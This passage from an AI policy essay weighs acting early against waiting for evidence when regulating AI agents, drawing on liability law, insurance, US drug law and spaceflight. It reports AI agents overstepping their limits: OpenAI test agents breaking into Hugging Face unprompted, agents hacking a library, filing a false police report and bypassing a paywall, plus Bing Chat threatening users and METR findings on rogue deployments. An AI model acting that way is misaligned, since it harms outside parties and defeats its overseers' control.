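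In the nonprofits' case, the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) names Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI companies as defendants alongside OpenAI. Besides the attack on Hugging Face, it lists several incidents, including an attempt to hack a university's digital library, a false report to the Philadelphia police, and the bypassing of a paywall to access Georgia's vote count data. As described, none of these killed or injured anyone, so SB 53 probably wouldn't have required a developer to report them either.

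Prosecutors could also try the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. LawAI thinks they have a reasonable argument, although courts would have to decide whose intent counts when an agent breaks into a system. It wants prosecutors to test the argument and Congress to extend the Act to developers and deployers who recklessly cause unauthorised access through their agents.

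The European Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as December, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Reuters. The investigations would be an important test of the powers the Commission gained in August, and the companies could raise the research exemption in their defence.

### The three proposals in Congress

Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three proposals, none of which was law as of 4 December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

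| Proposal | What sets it apart | What it might have done in July |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Sets no binding federal safety standards | Evaluators might have noticed the agents' behaviour, but OpenAI would have had no federal safety standard to meet |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Requires approval before a developer releases an advanced model | Little for a research model that OpenAI never planned to release |
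| SAFE AI Act (a discussion draft with one Republican backer) | Places government evaluators inside AI companies and makes developers liable for models' unintended actions against third parties | Evaluators could have seen the June warnings, and Hugging Face would have had a clearer claim |

The SAFE AI Act fits the July incident best, because it doesn't depend on a model's release and deals directly with harm to outsiders. But most of its measures would begin 18 months after it became law. Even if that happened on January 1, 2027, they would not start until July 2028, about two years after the attack.

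### Why one year can't settle the question

Early laws missed a great deal, but the July incident is a poor test of whether acting early is a mistake. California's law missed the break-in because of a few phrases about injury and catastrophic risk, and an earlier draft without them would probably have covered it. The EU's definition was older and fitted even worse, but the Commission had corrected for that with guidelines before the incident. The wording of these laws, and officials' ability to update it, mattered at least as much as when legislators passed them.

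Defenders of SB 53 can also say that the law was never meant for an incident this small. Its sponsors wanted the state to hear about catastrophes, and 2026 brought none. The public also can't count the law's successes, because incident reports are exempt from California's public records law and the state's first annual summary isn't due until January 2027. A developer may have reported a serious incident, or an engineer may have stopped a dangerous test because the company's published framework forbade it, without the public hearing of it.

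Laws written after an incident have hardly been tested. Officials mostly responded to the incident with old, general laws, using powers they already had to subpoena and sue. No court has ruled on California's case, and Congress has passed nothing. If the suit forces OpenAI to change its practices within a year, people who prefer to wait will have a good example of general law working without special rules for AI. If it is still in pretrial arguments in 2028, it will instead support those who want to legislate earlier.

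There is also no comparison group. OpenAI disclosed the break-in publicly without a clear legal duty to do so, but at the time it was already subject to new laws in California and Europe and expected more, so nobody can say how open it would have been without them. Other companies subject to the same laws may have had similar incidents and not disclosed them.

Better comparisons will be possible from January, when the same developers will have 72 hours to report an incident in New York and 15 days in California. If reports regularly reach New York before the damage is done, that would be evidence for the shorter deadline, provided both states publish enough for outsiders to check.

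## What is the case for building accountability before serious incidents?

On 4 December 2025, seven months before the Hugging Face break-in, 36 experts from 12 countries met privately in London to discuss serious AI incidents. They came from governments, AI companies, universities and civil society. According to The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness*, they disagreed about whether to act before harm occurs or in response to it.

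The precautionary side wanted organisations that deploy AI to work out in advance what could plausibly go wrong and how they would prevent it or respond. They argued that some harms can't be undone and can quickly grow into a wider crisis. The reactive side wanted to build the capacity to respond step by step, guided by real incidents. They said requirements set in advance can be burdensome, speculative and easy for opponents to attack as "overreach".

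The account doesn't record how many people held each view. Its recommendations favour precaution, which is unsurprising because the organisation behind it had co-presented a campaign for international "red lines" on AI that autumn.

Four arguments support the precautionary side, but they don't all support the same measures.

### Will it be too late to change course?

The British scholar David Collingridge described a dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can still change it but know too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are apparent, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). Croy (1996) retells Collingridge's example of the car in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. Designers could easily have changed the car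 in 1908, but nobody could foresee the air pollution. By the time everyone could see it, too much else depended on the car.

Applied to agents, the argument runs:

1. Once many businesses depend on agents, it becomes slow and expensive to change how agents identify themselves, keep records and connect to other systems.
2. Businesses are coming to depend on agents before anyone knows which harms will matter most.
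3. Therefore, governments and companies should build accountability now.

Collingridge's dilemma doesn't by itself justify acting early. Not knowing a technology's harms is a reason *not* to act, because people can write the wrong rule, and a wrong rule can become as hard to change as a wrong technology. Collingridge's answer was to prefer decisions that are easy to correct, where people discover a mistake quickly, it does little damage in the meantime, and they can fix it at little expense.

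The dilemma therefore supports only early measures that keep later choices open, such as a duty to keep logs, which is easy to revise. A single compulsory format for agent identifiers would not keep them open, and a large licensing system might not either, since companies that had paid for licences would have a reason to defend it even if it did little good.

Croy objects that being able to correct mistakes costs money, and nobody can decide how much to spend without predicting how common and serious the mistakes will be. People who know nothing about the future have no more reason to spend money on flexibility than on anything else. This objection is a serious problem for Collingridge, who thought such prediction impossible. It matters less for agents because, as Croy also points out, prediction comes in degrees. For example, people could foresee the effects of the electric car in 1990 far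 better than those of the car in 1908.

AI agents can cause familiar harms, such as unauthorised payments, stolen passwords and deleted records. Suppose logging an agent's actions costs a shop $200 a year, and having no logs would add $20,000 to the cost of a serious dispute. Logging is worthwhile if the shop expects such a dispute more than once a century, which it can judge without much foresight.

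Late control also works more often than the dilemma suggests. In *Social Control of Technological Risks*, Parson argues that experience since the 1970s refutes the dilemma's extreme form. Industrial countries, for example, put millions of dirty cars on the road and cleaned them up afterwards. Collingridge considered nuclear power the clearest case of his dilemma, but Parson counts it as a success, partly because a few technically competent organisations run the plants.

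There are also few frontier AI developers, so governments may be able to change those developers' practices fairly late. Far more businesses use agents, and the entrenchment argument is strongest for the systems those businesses share. Parson adds that cleaning up afterwards works only if the damage doesn't become sudden or irreversible first.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) describes how late control largely failed on the early internet, which engineers had designed for a small community whose members trusted each other. In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Morris, released a self-copying program that compromised 5–10% of all connected machines within a day. A court convicted Morris, but the conviction did not fix the network's weaknesses, which researchers had warned about for years. The comparison with AI is imperfect because developers can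 test AI systems in isolation and have more control over their release, though July's events make isolated testing less reassuring.

### Who controls the evidence?

Some policymakers and researchers want strong evidence of harm before governments commit to strict AI rules. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that this can make the evidence harder to get:

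1. Good regulation depends on evidence about what AI systems do.
2. Developers hold much of that evidence and have reasons to keep the unflattering parts to themselves.
3. Waiting leaves the evidence in their hands.
4. Therefore, the first rules should make developers produce evidence and share it.

In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause. Companies may have a legal reason not to write such problems down. Casper and colleagues quote advice warning businesses that an engineer's email about a design fault could help the other side in a lawsuit. A company that looks for dangers and records them may therefore do worse in court than one that never looks. If every large developer has to keep the same records, careless companies lose that advantage.

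#### Rules of process and rules of substance

A substantive rule limits what developers can do with their AI systems, and a process rule limits how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule, and a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. Casper and colleagues accept that limited evidence can be a good reason to postpone a substantive rule. But they argue that it is a reason to adopt a process rule, because the rule will produce some of the missing evidence.

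They propose 15 objectives, all of them about process. These include:

- registering frontier models with the government, including models for internal use
- risk assessments by independent third parties
- regular reports on how people use deployed systems and with what effects
- documents showing whether a developer can shut its systems down, and how
- protection for whistleblowers
- prompt reports of substantial incidents
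- letting courts compare a developer's safety documents with those of its competitors

By their count in February 2025, the European Union had fully achieved nine of the 15, and the United States had fully achieved one, a government AI institute. None of the seven jurisdictions they examined let courts compare documents in this way.

A rule that a person must approve every action an agent takes is a process rule, but it would make most agents useless. Casper and colleagues say that process rules are usually less burdensome, which is probably right, but legislators would still have to work out the burden of each rule. They also point out that leading developers have already promised to do the most demanding things on the list. This addresses the concern about burden for those developers, but not for a small firm that builds agents on another company's model.

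Companies may also fear that the information will lead to stricter rules or lawsuits. Casper and colleagues reply that evidence is supposed to persuade people, and that the information would have these effects only if it did so.

The objection that process rules may produce paperwork instead of evidence is harder to answer. California's SB 53 is mostly a process law, and it gave OpenAI no clear duty to report the break-in. Participants at the London meeting warned that compulsory reporting can lead companies to write poor reports just to comply. The Future Society adds that regulators rarely have both the expertise to interpret what developers disclose and the legal power to act on it.

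But OpenAI told California's investigators about many more losses of control than it had made public, which also supports the argument's second premise. Subpoenas still depend on a duty to keep records, so both kinds of rule are necessary.

#### The comparison with tobacco and fossil fuels

Casper and colleagues also argue that industries have often called for more evidence to delay regulation. They print three unattributed quotations, which are hard to tell apart, and invite readers to guess the sources. One comes from a cancer doctor testifying to Congress about tobacco in 1965, one from an opponent of climate action in 1990, and one from members of Congress who opposed a California AI bill in 2024.

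They also criticise a 2024 article that called for evidence-based AI policy, saying that five of its 17 authors had industry ties that it didn't disclose. The article was later updated with a note that several authors had unlisted affiliations, but the note didn't name those affiliations.

Critics can fairly object that the comparison with tobacco attacks people's motives instead of their reasons. A request for evidence may be sensible even if the person making it profits from the delay. People can also make similar arguments in different situations. By 1965 there was strong evidence that smoking causes cancer, whereas much of the evidence about severe harm from AI doesn't exist yet. AI Frontiers' *Smokescreen*, which is sympathetic to the comparison, concedes that some leading figures in AI draw attention to the risks. Bommasani and colleagues also use the tobacco and oil industries as examples,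 but say they don't mean to attribute the same motives to AI companies.

Industry ties may also be too common to be a useful warning. *Smokescreen* cites a 2020 study of a few prestigious universities, in which 88% of AI faculty had received funding from big technology companies or worked for them. Researchers who want stricter rules presumably have such ties too. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), a study of the evidence in public comments to US regulators, distinguishes, without relying on motive, between "issue advocates", whose evidence narrows the choice towards a policy they already favour, and "honest brokers", whose evidence widens it.

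The argument holds without the comparison. Even an honest developer has little reason to pay for a study that might embarrass it, and outsiders can't do the study without access. The two camps are also closer than they appear. Rishi Bommasani, first-named author of the criticised article, was also a lead writer of the California report, which recommends third-party assessment, whistleblower protection and incident reporting.

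### Could the first serious incident be too large to learn from?

Anyone who plans to learn from incidents assumes that there will be a chance to use the lesson. The argument from irreversibility denies this:

1. People can learn from an incident only if they are still able to correct its cause.
2. An agent could cause an incident so large, or so fast, that they would not be.
3. Therefore, society should not rely on the first serious incident to show it what to build.

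The second premise requires an incident that leaves society as a whole unable to change course, such as a lasting loss of control over a large number of agents. A harm that is irreversible only for its victims, such as a death, isn't enough, because other people can still find the cause and prevent the next one.

*Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) explains how a small fault might grow into a much larger failure. In connected systems, a power cut can take down the internet and so cause more power cuts. Agents that run on the same model may share its weaknesses and fail together. Nearly all of the 30 agents in the survey by Staufer and colleagues relied on three families of models. Kolt and colleagues compare early action to closing borders at the start of an epidemic, when the measure is most effective but people have the least information.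 They think AI systems in closed settings probably pose less severe risks.

Nobody has a reliable estimate of how likely such an incident is. Bommasani and colleagues found in June 2025 that some experts expected society-wide harm within months, while others thought it was decades away. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, quoted by Casper and colleagues, call it "not meaningful" to estimate the probability of disaster from human-level AI, because there is no past data to calibrate a prediction. METR's findings from early 2026 suggest that agents could not then have kept a large rogue deployment going against a determined company. That made an unrecoverable incident unlikely at the time, but METR expected this to change within months.

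However, a lack of data isn't evidence of safety. Casper and colleagues point out that the space shuttle Challenger flew successfully nine times before it exploded in 1986. At 95% confidence, nine successful flights can't rule out a failure rate as high as 28%.

Sceptics can reply that this reasoning would justify any precaution against any imaginable disaster. One sensible limit is to start with measures, such as logs and tested stop controls, that would also be worth having for ordinary incidents.

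Accountability is also an odd remedy for an irreversible disaster, because it comes after the event. If nobody is left in a position to demand an explanation, logs and penalties are useless. The argument more directly supports prevention, such as tightening permissions or refusing to run certain tests. It supports accountability mainly because smaller incidents may come first, as they did at OpenAI in May and June.

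The Future Society recommends making reporting compulsory for severe incidents but voluntary for near misses, which looks too weak. If the worst incidents leave no second chance, near misses are the most valuable ones to hear about, and OpenAI's conduct in 2026 suggests that companies won't always volunteer them in time.

Parson describes a precedent for this kind of precaution. In the 1970s, biologists paused experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, in case a modified organism escaped and spread. After assessing the risk, they resumed under tighter laboratory rules, and no disaster followed. Parson admits that this could have been due to good management or just luck. The scientists also belonged to a small community and depended heavily on public funding, which made their pause much easier to organise than one among competing AI companies would be.

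### Do laws passed after disasters turn out badly?

The last argument is about the quality of the law:

1. After a disaster, legislators act quickly and under public pressure.
2. Laws written in this way fit the last disaster and miss the next one.
3. Therefore, legislators should write the rules while they have time to think.

Disasters seem to prompt legislation. According to *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007), scholars commonly observe that new regulatory laws follow crises, tragedies or scandals. Whether those laws are poor is a separate question, and US drug law offers two good tests of it.

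In 1937 a Tennessee company sold a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a new drug for infections, without testing whether it was poisonous. The drug was dissolved in diethylene glycol, a toxic chemical related to antifreeze. The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937* puts the deaths at 71 adults and 34 children. *Elixirs, diluents, and the passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug and Cosmetic Act* (1995) explains that the law did not require a safety test before sale. Officials could seize the bottles only because the word "elixir" on the label falsely implied that the product contained alcohol. Congress passed the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act in 1938.

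The bill that became the Act had been waiting for five years when the deaths led Congress to pass it. According to Ballentine (1981), in *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death*, the existing law of 1906 was widely recognised as obsolete by the 1930s. Most of the arguments about its replacement had been settled by 1937, but Congress had stalled.

The public outcry also led Congress to strengthen the bill's drug provisions, so passing the earlier version might not have prevented the poisonings. Congress required companies to show that any new drug was safe before they could sell it, rather than just banning the solvent that had caused the poisonings.

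That requirement, made law after a poisoning, later helped protect Americans from a very different kind of harm, caused by thalidomide, a sedative that many women took during pregnancy. Over 10,000 babies were born with severe physical abnormalities (Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues, 2025, *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights, Is It Innovation at All?*), most of them outside the United States. In the United States, Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), had used the 1938 Act to hold up the drug's application and ask for more safety data.

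Congress responded to thalidomide with the Kefauver-Harris Amendments of 1962, which required rigorous trials. Their value is disputed, although Eguiluz and colleagues regard them as a foundation of modern drug safety. The amendments made companies prove that a drug worked, but the problem with thalidomide was that it was dangerous. Senator Estes Kefauver had been pressing for drug reform before the scandal, and the scandal gave his bill a chance to pass.

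The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that the 1962 amendments had cut the number of new drugs by more than half and done patients more harm than good. Defenders reply that the number was already falling before 1962, and that some of the missing drugs would not have worked. Reason's *The Conquering Bureaucracy*, a review of a history of the FDA, describes officials who exploited opportunities to expand their influence. If the amendments were a poor law, it was because they required too much, not because they fit the last disaster too closely.

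Congress also kept changing the rules. *History of Federal Regulation* lists four more federal laws between 1938 and 1962. Two famous statutes can't show how laws passed after disasters usually turn out, but they are evidence that such laws don't have to be narrow or permanent.

They support the more modest claim that what legislators pass after a disaster depends heavily on what someone has already drafted. People who prefer to wait could accept this and still put off passing the drafts, but 105 people died while the 1938 bill was waiting to be passed.

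A draft law also needs an agency to carry it out. In 1937 the United States already had a drug regulator, which had begun in 1906 with weak powers to police claims about ingredients, so Congress could strengthen it. The Future Society warns that the skills and working relationships needed to respond to an AI emergency take years to develop. If Congress passed one of its three AI proposals in the week after a disaster, the new regulator would still need to hire investigators.

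## What is the case for waiting for incidents and evidence?

People who would rather wait think nobody yet understands AI agents well enough to write strict rules that make sense, even if a regulator has investigators ready to enforce them. They also think courts can handle most of the harm in the meantime, and that a bad rule would itself do harm.

### How much evidence should a strict rule need?

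In September 2024, five days before Governor Newsom vetoed California's AI safety bill SB 1047, 17 researchers published a short statement of this view, *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora et al., 2024). They pointed out that experts disagreed about which AI risks mattered most, when they would appear and who should deal with them, and argued that "highly committal policy" should therefore meet a high standard of evidence. They warned that a major law passed without a clear understanding of the risks might do more harm than good.

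The article doesn't define "highly committal", but the phrase most naturally describes a rule that is expensive to follow and hard to reverse, such as a licensing system. The article recommends judging AI by its marginal risk, which is the danger it adds to what people could already do with existing technology. If an agent helps a thief guess passwords, for example, the marginal risk includes only the thefts that ordinary software wouldn't have made possible. Martin Casado of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, whom Casper and colleagues quote, goes further and argues that governments should leave the existing rules alone until they understand these marginal risks.

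Bommasani and colleagues wanted governments to take some steps while they waited. They thought a register of capable models might improve transparency, and they wanted early-warning systems "as soon as possible", including reports of how people had misused AI and what resulted. Casper and colleagues, who criticise the article, want both. On registers and reporting, the two groups mostly disagree about urgency. Casper and colleagues would require disclosure now, whereas the 2024 article leaves much of what developers should disclose, and to whom, for further study.

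A larger disagreement remains over licences, bans and compulsory approval before release, because the article doesn't say how much evidence would be enough. Without an agreed standard, opponents of a rule can keep asking for more research. The newsletter Transformer noted in 2024 that many people calling for evidence-based policy were sceptical of catastrophic risk and critical of SB 1047. Some seemed to mean that governments shouldn't address such risks until more was known.

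The best argument against waiting is that thousands of businesses may reorganise their work around agents while researchers gather evidence, and reversing that may be harder than repealing a law. A fair test would require evidence from both sides, including evidence that waiting is safe.

The evidence has also changed since 2024. The July attack showed that agents can break into another company's computers during a test without anyone telling them to. That is good evidence for stricter rules on how developers isolate and monitor hacking tests, but much weaker evidence for rules meant to prevent mass casualties, since nobody was hurt. Someone who accepts the 2024 standard could therefore support the first kind of rule now and still oppose the second.

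### From evidence to resilience

Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist and one of the 17 authors, made a broader argument with Sayash Kapoor in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They compared AI to electricity and the internet, which they called "normal" technologies despite their enormous effects, and objected to treating AI as a separate species that might become superintelligent. Bommasani helped lead the California report of June 2025.

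In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. But they expect people and organisations to change more slowly, and think this will determine how quickly AI affects society. Faster drug discovery, for instance, wouldn't produce cures at the same speed, because clinical trials take years.

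They disagree with people who think superintelligence will remove such bottlenecks, and with people who want to protect existing institutions from change. They accept that slowing down can provide valuable time, but object when preserving the status quo becomes a goal in itself. Their examples are resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers, and bans on legal advice from AI.

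If AI's effects arrive slowly, governments have more time to learn from small incidents before large ones become possible. The effects of many ordinary uses, such as handling insurance claims, will probably arrive slowly because each company has to reorganise its work first. The argument is weaker for agents that break into computers. Hugging Face didn't have to adopt OpenAI's agents or reorganise its work for them to attack it.

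In their 2026 essay, Kapoor and colleagues put most weight on resilience, society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. They call it the most neglected defence against AI risks. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so rules for a few leading developers can't be the only protection. A resilient company would keep backups that agents can't delete, fix known software flaws quickly and be able to cancel stolen passwords. These measures work even when nobody knows whose agent is responsible. Hugging Face, for example, shut out its intruder before learning that it was OpenAI's.

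But resilience doesn't justify delay, because a backup made after a deletion is useless. It also can't replace accountability. Hugging Face's defenders could remove the agents from its own servers but couldn't make OpenAI change its tests. Kapoor and colleagues could agree with both points, since they want institutional reform and better measurement of AI progress. Over two years they have shifted their focus from what evidence a law should need towards what society should build, and their position now gives little support to anyone who simply wants to wait and see.

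### Can courts manage with the law they have?

A second argument for waiting is that existing law already covers AI agents. Someone is negligent if they cause harm by failing to take reasonable care. Under product liability, a manufacturer can be responsible for harm from a defective product, often without proof of carelessness. Agency law determines when one party's actions bind another, as when an employee signs a contract for a company.

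Suppose the online shop's purchasing agent buys $4,800 of boxes despite its $500 limit. A court could handle the dispute without a new law about agents. It could use agency law to decide whether the wholesaler reasonably believed the agent had authority to buy, negligence law to decide whether the shop should have enforced the limit in its payment system, and product liability law to decide whether the supplier's latest update to the agent was defective.

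In *Liability for AI Agents* (2025), Maarten Herbosch, a legal scholar at KU Leuven, considers how far tort law, the law of compensation for harm, can deal with such cases. He acknowledges that agents loosen the link between what a person intends and what a system does. But according to The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, he concludes that agents don't require a fundamental change in the law.

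Courts have already shown some willingness to hold companies responsible for AI output. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) describes a German ruling from June that made Google liable for its AI search summaries. Google argued that users could check the answers themselves. The court rejected this and treated the summaries as "above all an expression of Google's business activities". The case concerned published statements, not an agent's actions, but the same reasoning could make it hard for a company that offers an agent to the public to deny responsibility for what the agent does.

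Legislators can also close a legal gap without creating a regulator. California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously (Srinivasan 2026). Claimants still have to prove the rest of their case. Srinivasan adds that current thinking about liability assumes a simple chain of developer, deployer and user, which fits poorly when several agents interact. If a buying agent and a selling agent agree on an absurd price, each side can blame the other's agent.

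#### The gap for developers

The developer that trained the model may be the hardest party to hold liable. In *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, Rossini (2026) finds that essential gaps in liability remain, "especially for AI model developers".

According to the legal guide Agent Liability, when an AI agent harms a customer, the deployer normally has to answer to that customer because it chose the agent and authorised it to act. The model's developer usually has no direct legal relationship with the customer. The deployer may try to recover its loss from the developer, but a small shop has little power to negotiate a contract that allows this.

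Agency law doesn't help much, because it treats the user as the principal, the person on whose behalf the agent acts. Lee argues in *AI Agents' Shadow Principals* that developers also shape what an agent does in a transaction, and that agency law has no adequate way to account for this. For instance, if a shopping agent favours sellers that pay its developer, the user may be bound by a purchase that served the developer's interests.

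Product liability applies directly to manufacturers, but Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz's *Agentic AI Part II* notes that it developed around physical goods. American courts also generally don't allow product liability claims for purely financial losses, such as those from a mistaken payment. Europe will test a broader version from 9 December 2026, when its revised Product Liability Directive brings AI systems under liability without fault and makes defects easier to prove. The directive compensates only individuals, though, so a company in Hugging Face's position couldn't claim under it.

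Traffic law is another model. The think tank interface describes how British law moves responsibility from the driver to the manufacturer or software developer as a vehicle takes over the driving. It proposes grading agents by autonomy so that courts and insurers can assign responsibility for them in a similar way. The comparison supports acting early more than waiting, because Parliament passed the first of these rules in 2018, before the public could buy self-driving cars.

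In *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, Weil (2026) also sees liability as a good way to control agents but thinks legislators must change the law first. So people can prefer liability to regulation and still oppose waiting.

### When does liability work better than regulation?

Economist Steven Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) compares two ways to make people take sensible precautions. Liability threatens them with having to pay for harm, while regulation requires the precautions directly. Which works better depends on who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer can pay, whether a victim is likely to sue, and what each system costs to run.

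Liability works well when companies understand their risks better than the government does, because it lets them choose their own precautions. This favours liability for agents, since a developer knows its model and a shop knows its checkout better than a regulator would. But some risks are visible only across many companies. No single shop could tell that the update behind its mistaken payment had caused the same problem at eleven others.

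**Can the injurer pay?** The threat of paying $5 million deters a firm that owns only $200,000 no more than the threat of paying $200,000 would. The largest developers could pay for an incident like the one in July, but many firms that deploy agents could not pay for a serious one. A catastrophe could cost more than even the largest developer could pay.

To sue, victims have to notice the harm, find out who caused it and prove it. This is hard when an agent caused the harm, because few agents carry an identifier that leads to an owner and many leave no detailed log that a customer can see. Victims with small losses may not bother to sue, so an agent that overcharges a thousand people by $4 each would cause $4,000 of harm and probably no lawsuits.

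Liability probably costs less to run than regulation. Courts act only after somebody is harmed, and most agents probably never cause serious harm, whereas every regulated firm has to comply all year. A single case about an agent could still be very expensive if experts have to reconstruct what the model did.

A simple calculation shows how the second and third conditions weaken a firm's incentives. Suppose a precaution costs k and would remove a yearly risk p of causing harm H. If victims succeed in court with probability q, and the firm can pay at most A, the firm saves money by taking the precaution only when

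**p × q × (the smaller of H and A) > k**

If a $5 million harm has a 1% chance of happening each year, the expected harm is $50,000 a year, so a $10,000 precaution against it is well worth its cost to society.

| Firm | Most it can pay | Chance that victims succeed | Expected yearly liability | Worth $10,000 to the firm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large developer | Over $5 million | 50% | $25,000 | Yes |
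| Large developer with agents that are hard to trace | Over $5 million | 10% | $5,000 | No |
| Small shop | $200,000 | 50% | $1,000 | No |
| Small shop whose agents are always traced | $200,000 | 100% | $2,000 | No |

Better identifiers and logs would restore the large developer's incentive to take precautions, without a rule about which ones to take. They would barely affect the small shop, which needs either insurance or a direct requirement. The calculation leaves out reputational damage, which may deter a well-known developer more than a lawsuit would.

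Shavell thought society could use both liability and regulation. A companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983), shows why neither works perfectly alone. Regulators don't know enough about each firm's risks, and firms that may escape a lawsuit or be unable to pay damages take too little care. A modest legal minimum can make careless firms take more care, while liability gives firms with unusual risks a reason to do more than the minimum.

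A government that relies on liability also can't put everything off until an incident, because courts depend on records kept beforehand. Courts also have to decide what reasonable care means, and without some agreed practice to compare a developer with, the first few judges would largely have to decide for themselves. *AI Agents & Liability* suggests using technical research to identify which harms developers should foresee and what they could reasonably do about them.

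### Could insurers do the regulating?

Insurance can make up for an injurer's lack of money. If the small shop carried $5 million of cover and its insurer charged less to customers who took the $10,000 precaution, the shop might then have a reason to take it.

*Tort Liability and Governance for Artificial Intelligence* (Saunders-Medina, 2025) reports on an October 2024 panel on this subject held by RAND, a research organisation. Panellists thought insurers could require customers to document, test and monitor their AI systems. An insurer can usually revise such terms when a policy comes up for renewal, much faster than most legislatures can amend a law. One of the four panellists was a vice president of an insurance trade association, so some enthusiasm for insurers was likely, but the mechanism is familiar. Utah already requires the company behind its acne-prescribing system to carry malpractice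 insurance.

Insurance can improve safety only if the insurer knows which customers are careful. If it charges everyone the same, a customer may become more careless once somebody else will pay. Insurers normally learn about risk from past claims, and agents haven't produced many. Insurers also prefer customers whose losses are unrelated. Nearly all the agents that Staufer and colleagues studied rely on three families of models, so one faulty update could produce thousands of claims in a week. An insurer could protect itself with exclusions or low limits, but that would leave victims of the worst incidents without cover.

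Insurers would benefit from the logs and incident reports that advocates of early oversight want to introduce. A government that hopes to rely on insurance but waits for claims to accumulate would have to accept some expensive years of learning.

### What does a bad early rule cost?

Another argument for waiting is that early rules contain mistakes that last. Saunders-Medina reports the panel's concern that detailed rules could lock in outdated assumptions about what AI can do.

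Early AI laws have already contained mistakes. The EU's and California's definitions of an incident fit the Hugging Face break-in poorly. Bommasani and colleagues wrote in 2024 that no solid evidence supported the computing-power thresholds in American and European policy, but California's SB 53 still uses such a threshold.

These mistakes left gaps, however, and a rule with gaps is little worse than no rule unless it makes people think they are protected. A rule that demands too much is more worrying. Neither the 2024 article nor the RAND panel's summary quantifies the harm such a rule would do in AI.

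The best-known estimate from another field is Peltzman's estimate of the new medicines lost to the 1962 drug amendments. If Peltzman was right, the amendments show that strict rules can do great harm. They don't show that early rules do more harm than late ones, because Congress passed them after a disaster.

Compliance can also favour large companies, because much of its cost doesn't depend on a firm's size. A rule that requires $500,000 of staff and paperwork a year costs 0.1% of revenue for a company earning $500 million and 10% for one earning $5 million. Legislators can avoid most of this disparity by exempting smaller firms, as SB 53 does for its heavier duties, but an exempt firm can still run a dangerous agent on a large developer's model.

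The harm from delay is harder to see because nobody files an incident report about it. If an agent would prevent ten medication errors a month, a rule that holds it back for six months allows 60 errors. The delay is worthwhile only if it prevents more harm than that, for example by revealing a fault before thousands of patients use the system. Utah's pilots could help measure this, because physicians are recording how often they disagree with the systems while patients wait for wider access.

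This argument is strong against some rules, such as requiring a person to approve every action, and weak against others, such as requiring a firm to keep text logs. The RAND panellists themselves praised a 2023 bulletin from American insurance commissioners that asks insurers to document the AI models they use. By May 2025, 24 states had adopted it.

### A law that waits: commercial spaceflight

The United States has tried waiting as a deliberate policy for private spaceflight. In 2004 Congress barred the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) from making most rules to protect the people on board. Flying's *FAA Readies to Regulate Commercial Human Spaceflight Safety* quotes the FAA as saying it can't regulate their safety "absent death, serious injury, or a close call".

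Supporters call this a "learning period". It was meant to let a young industry mature without burdensome rules, while companies told passengers in writing about the risks, including that the government hadn't certified the spacecraft. Congress first set the period to end in 2012 and has extended it several times. According to the FAA's *Human Space Flight* page, it now ends on 1 January 2028, more than 23 years after it began.

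The Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of Commercial Human Spaceflight Safety* (2025) reports that companies had flown 51 missions with people on board by May 2025, more of them since 2021 than in the previous 17 years. No passenger had died. The one accident that would have allowed the FAA to write new rules came in 2014, when Virgin Galactic's SpaceShipTwo crashed on a test flight, killing one crew member and injuring another.

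People who favour waiting can reasonably call this a success, because the industry grew without the burden of rules designed for the spacecraft of 2004. After the 2014 crash, the FAA wrote no new rules and the official investigators didn't recommend any, so a regulator with this kind of trigger doesn't have to overreact to the first accident.

But people have learned surprisingly little about safety from the wait. One catastrophic failure in 36 suborbital flights is a rate of 2.8%, and a record of about 15 orbital flights without a failure is still consistent with a rate as high as 18%. NASA requires spacecraft that carry its astronauts to have an estimated risk of losing the crew below 1 in 270. By the rule of three, confirming that from experience would take about 810 flights without losing a crew. Agents perform far more tasks than rockets make flights, so people would learn about common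 agent failures much faster by waiting, but they would learn about rare catastrophes almost as slowly as with rockets.

Without compulsory reporting, a learning period also depends on companies choosing to share what they learn. They may withhold data on mishaps for fear of helping competitors, according to a 2023 RAND study summarised by the Congressional Research Service. This could hold back the voluntary safety standards that the learning period was meant to encourage.

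It has also been hard to agree on when to stop waiting. RAND researchers interviewed people about the official signs that the commercial human spaceflight industry was ready for regulation. Most interviewees found the signs vague and unhelpful, "perhaps deliberately so", as Payload quotes the study. The FAA said in 2023 that both it and the industry were ready for a new safety framework. Two years later, an industry committee still described the sector as being at an early stage of development, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Commercial Human Spaceflight Safety Regulations*. If nobody defines readiness in advance, the companies that would be regulated can always say the industry isn't ready.

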